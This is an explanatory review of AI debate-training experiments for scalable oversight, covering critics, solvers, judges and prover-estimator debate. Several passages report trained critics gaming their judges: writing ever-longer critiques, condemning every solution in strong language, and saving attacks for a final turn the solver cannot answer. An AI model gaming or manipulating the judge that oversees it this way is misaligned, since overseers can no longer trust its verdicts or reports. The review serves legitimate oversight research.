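Bob's critiques were limited to 50, 100 or 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will lead to judge hacking by default unless the rules restrain the players. However, a word limit may not leave Bob enough room to explain a subtle error.

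After training, the developers would keep only Alice's first answer. Kenton and colleagues therefore accept that Bob may lie, and compare him to a lawyer who argues as hard as he can regardless of the facts. Accepting this is reasonable only if Bob's objections hurt wrong answers more than right ones. If the judge believed every objection equally, Alice would gain nothing by solving the problem correctly.

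The researchers also tested a weaker judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. This judge could hardly solve the problems itself, and its verdicts deteriorated faster. Bob's critique slowed the decline, and when Alice could also reply, her accuracy nearly matched her accuracy with the ordinary judge and no rebuttal. In preliminary runs with the ordinary judge, the rebuttal did not help.

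The maths task removed some of the help debate is meant to give, because the judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was right. A solution with a faulty step can still end in the right answer, so even when Bob found a real mistake, the judge might have had to solve the problem on its own. Debate might help more if the judge only had to rule on the disputed step. It might do worse on subjective tasks, where no calculation can settle the argument.

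### A better solver and a less reliable judge

Kenton and colleagues compare their experiment with a similar one from 2026, in which Wells, Velja and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to propose solutions to maths problems and to criticise them. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B was the judge. The proposer's accuracy rose during training and ended between that of a proposer trained without a critic and that of one trained on the answer key.

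But the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong language. In a longer version of the debate, the critic learned to approve the solution at first and attack it in the last message, when the proposer couldn't reply.

The proposer could still improve because training compared several attempts at the same problem. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. It rejects most correct solutions, but a correct solution still gets four times as much reward as a wrong one on average. A judge can therefore become much less accurate and still help the proposer improve, as long as it accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones.

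The proposer trained without a critic also became more accurate in these runs, so the hacking that DeepMind saw in every setup doesn't always occur in experiments of this length. However, the main comparison used only one run of each kind.

Kenton and colleagues suggest that Qwen could already solve and check most of these problems, so the other team had to handicap it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens, or pieces of words. DeepMind used harder problems that left both roles room to improve. Critique length may also matter, since the Qwen critic could write several hundred words at a time, far more than DeepMind allowed Bob.

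### Does the critic need training?

Kenton and colleagues conclude that training Bob alongside Alice is essential, because debates against a fixed critic did no better than the baseline in preliminary runs. They also cite a 2026 experiment by Gould and colleagues that suggests otherwise. That team imitated training without changing any model, by generating many solutions and critiques and selecting the ones that the judge scored as most effective for each side. Adding a critic improved the selected solutions, but selecting the most damaging critiques added little.

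The two results may be compatible. Selection can only find arguments that a model already writes fairly often, whereas training can gradually produce new ones. A fixed critic may cope with the tricks a solver starts with but not those it learns later. Neither result is firm, because DeepMind's comparison was preliminary and the selection experiment was too noisy to rule out a small benefit from a better critic.

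### Prover-estimator debate with a very small model

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models for prover-estimator debate, in which a prover splits its claim into subclaims and an estimator gives each one a probability. They used Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion parameters. The claims were about answers to QuALITY questions, and the estimator could read the passage each question was about. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the final subclaims in place of humans.

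The estimator's accuracy stayed at about 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from the original model's. Versions with three and eight billion parameters showed no clear improvement either.

Guan and Hou write in their abstract that the agents learned to "exploit estimator weaknesses" or settled into uninformative play. Their measurements support only a failure to learn, because the prover hardly changed during training. The prover also had few chances to learn, since training lasted up to 100 rounds and it was updated only every fifth round, at most 20 times.

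Guan and Hou's estimator also differs from the one in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' original protocol, which is the prover's opponent and doesn't need to know which subclaims are true. Guan and Hou call theirs a trusted agent and trained it to match the larger models' judgements of the subclaims. Supplying correct labels for the subclaims removes much of the protocol's benefit, because people are supposed to judge only the last subclaim. Guan and Hou did follow the theory in letting the estimator adapt more often than the prover.

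Testing a model this small can show that the protocol is hard to get started, but not much about its incentives. The theorem's guarantee for honest provers assumes that the prover can break an argument into relevant parts and answer every subclaim. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout. Guan and Hou argue that the failure isn't only a matter of scale, but they also list model size and computing power among their limitations. They recommend first training the estimator on clear, relevant subclaims until its probabilities are reliable. They didn't test obfuscated arguments, the problem the protocol was designed to solve.

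### Why training may not reach the equilibrium

The theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues applies only if training reaches a particular equilibrium. Gradient training, which improves a model through many small adjustments, may never reach it. Training can stall when rewards are noisy, or the two sides can keep adapting to each other without settling.

Kenton and colleagues checked for such cycles by having each version of Alice debate slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. Alice improved against a fixed Bob until about 40% of the way through training, and Bob improved against a fixed Alice until about 25%. After that, neither improved consistently, and the researchers saw no clear cycles. Training had roughly settled, but Alice's accuracy was still 2.6 points below what she reached with the answer key, and the researchers don't know why.

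The results of training depend partly on the judge. The theory assumes that whoever settles the last disputed point gets it right, but a debater in training earns the same reward for finding a point the judge gets wrong as for being right.

| Study | What learned | What stayed fixed | What the judge could check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radhakrishnan at Anthropic | Debaters and judge | The assigned answers | Quotations from a hidden passage | Judge 4.6 points more accurate |
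| Arnesen and colleagues | Debaters | The judge and the assigned answers | Quotations from a hidden passage | Judge 4 points more accurate |
| Kenton and colleagues | Defender and critic | The judge | Many of the solutions, since it could solve two thirds of the problems | Solver better, judge steady |
| Wells, Velja and colleagues | Proposer and critic | The judge | Less, with the weaker judge | Solver better, judge worse |
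| Guan and Hou | Prover and estimator | The models that judged the last subclaims | Short claims about a passage, with noisy verdicts | No clear learning |

The judge's ability to check what it reads is the best-supported explanation for the different outcomes in the maths experiments, because both teams varied it. DeepMind's judge became unreliable faster when it could no longer reason at length. When Wells, Velja and colleagues used Qwen itself as the judge, it also began to reject more correct solutions, but more slowly than Llama did. In the QuALITY debates, software marked which quotations came from the passage, so inventing a quotation was unlikely to help debaters, who could win by finding better evidence.

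How much the critic can write is another likely cause of the difference between DeepMind's results and those of Wells, Velja and colleagues, since DeepMind's own debates failed without a word limit. Nobody has yet trained the same models on the same problems with different judges and word limits, which would show how much each matters.
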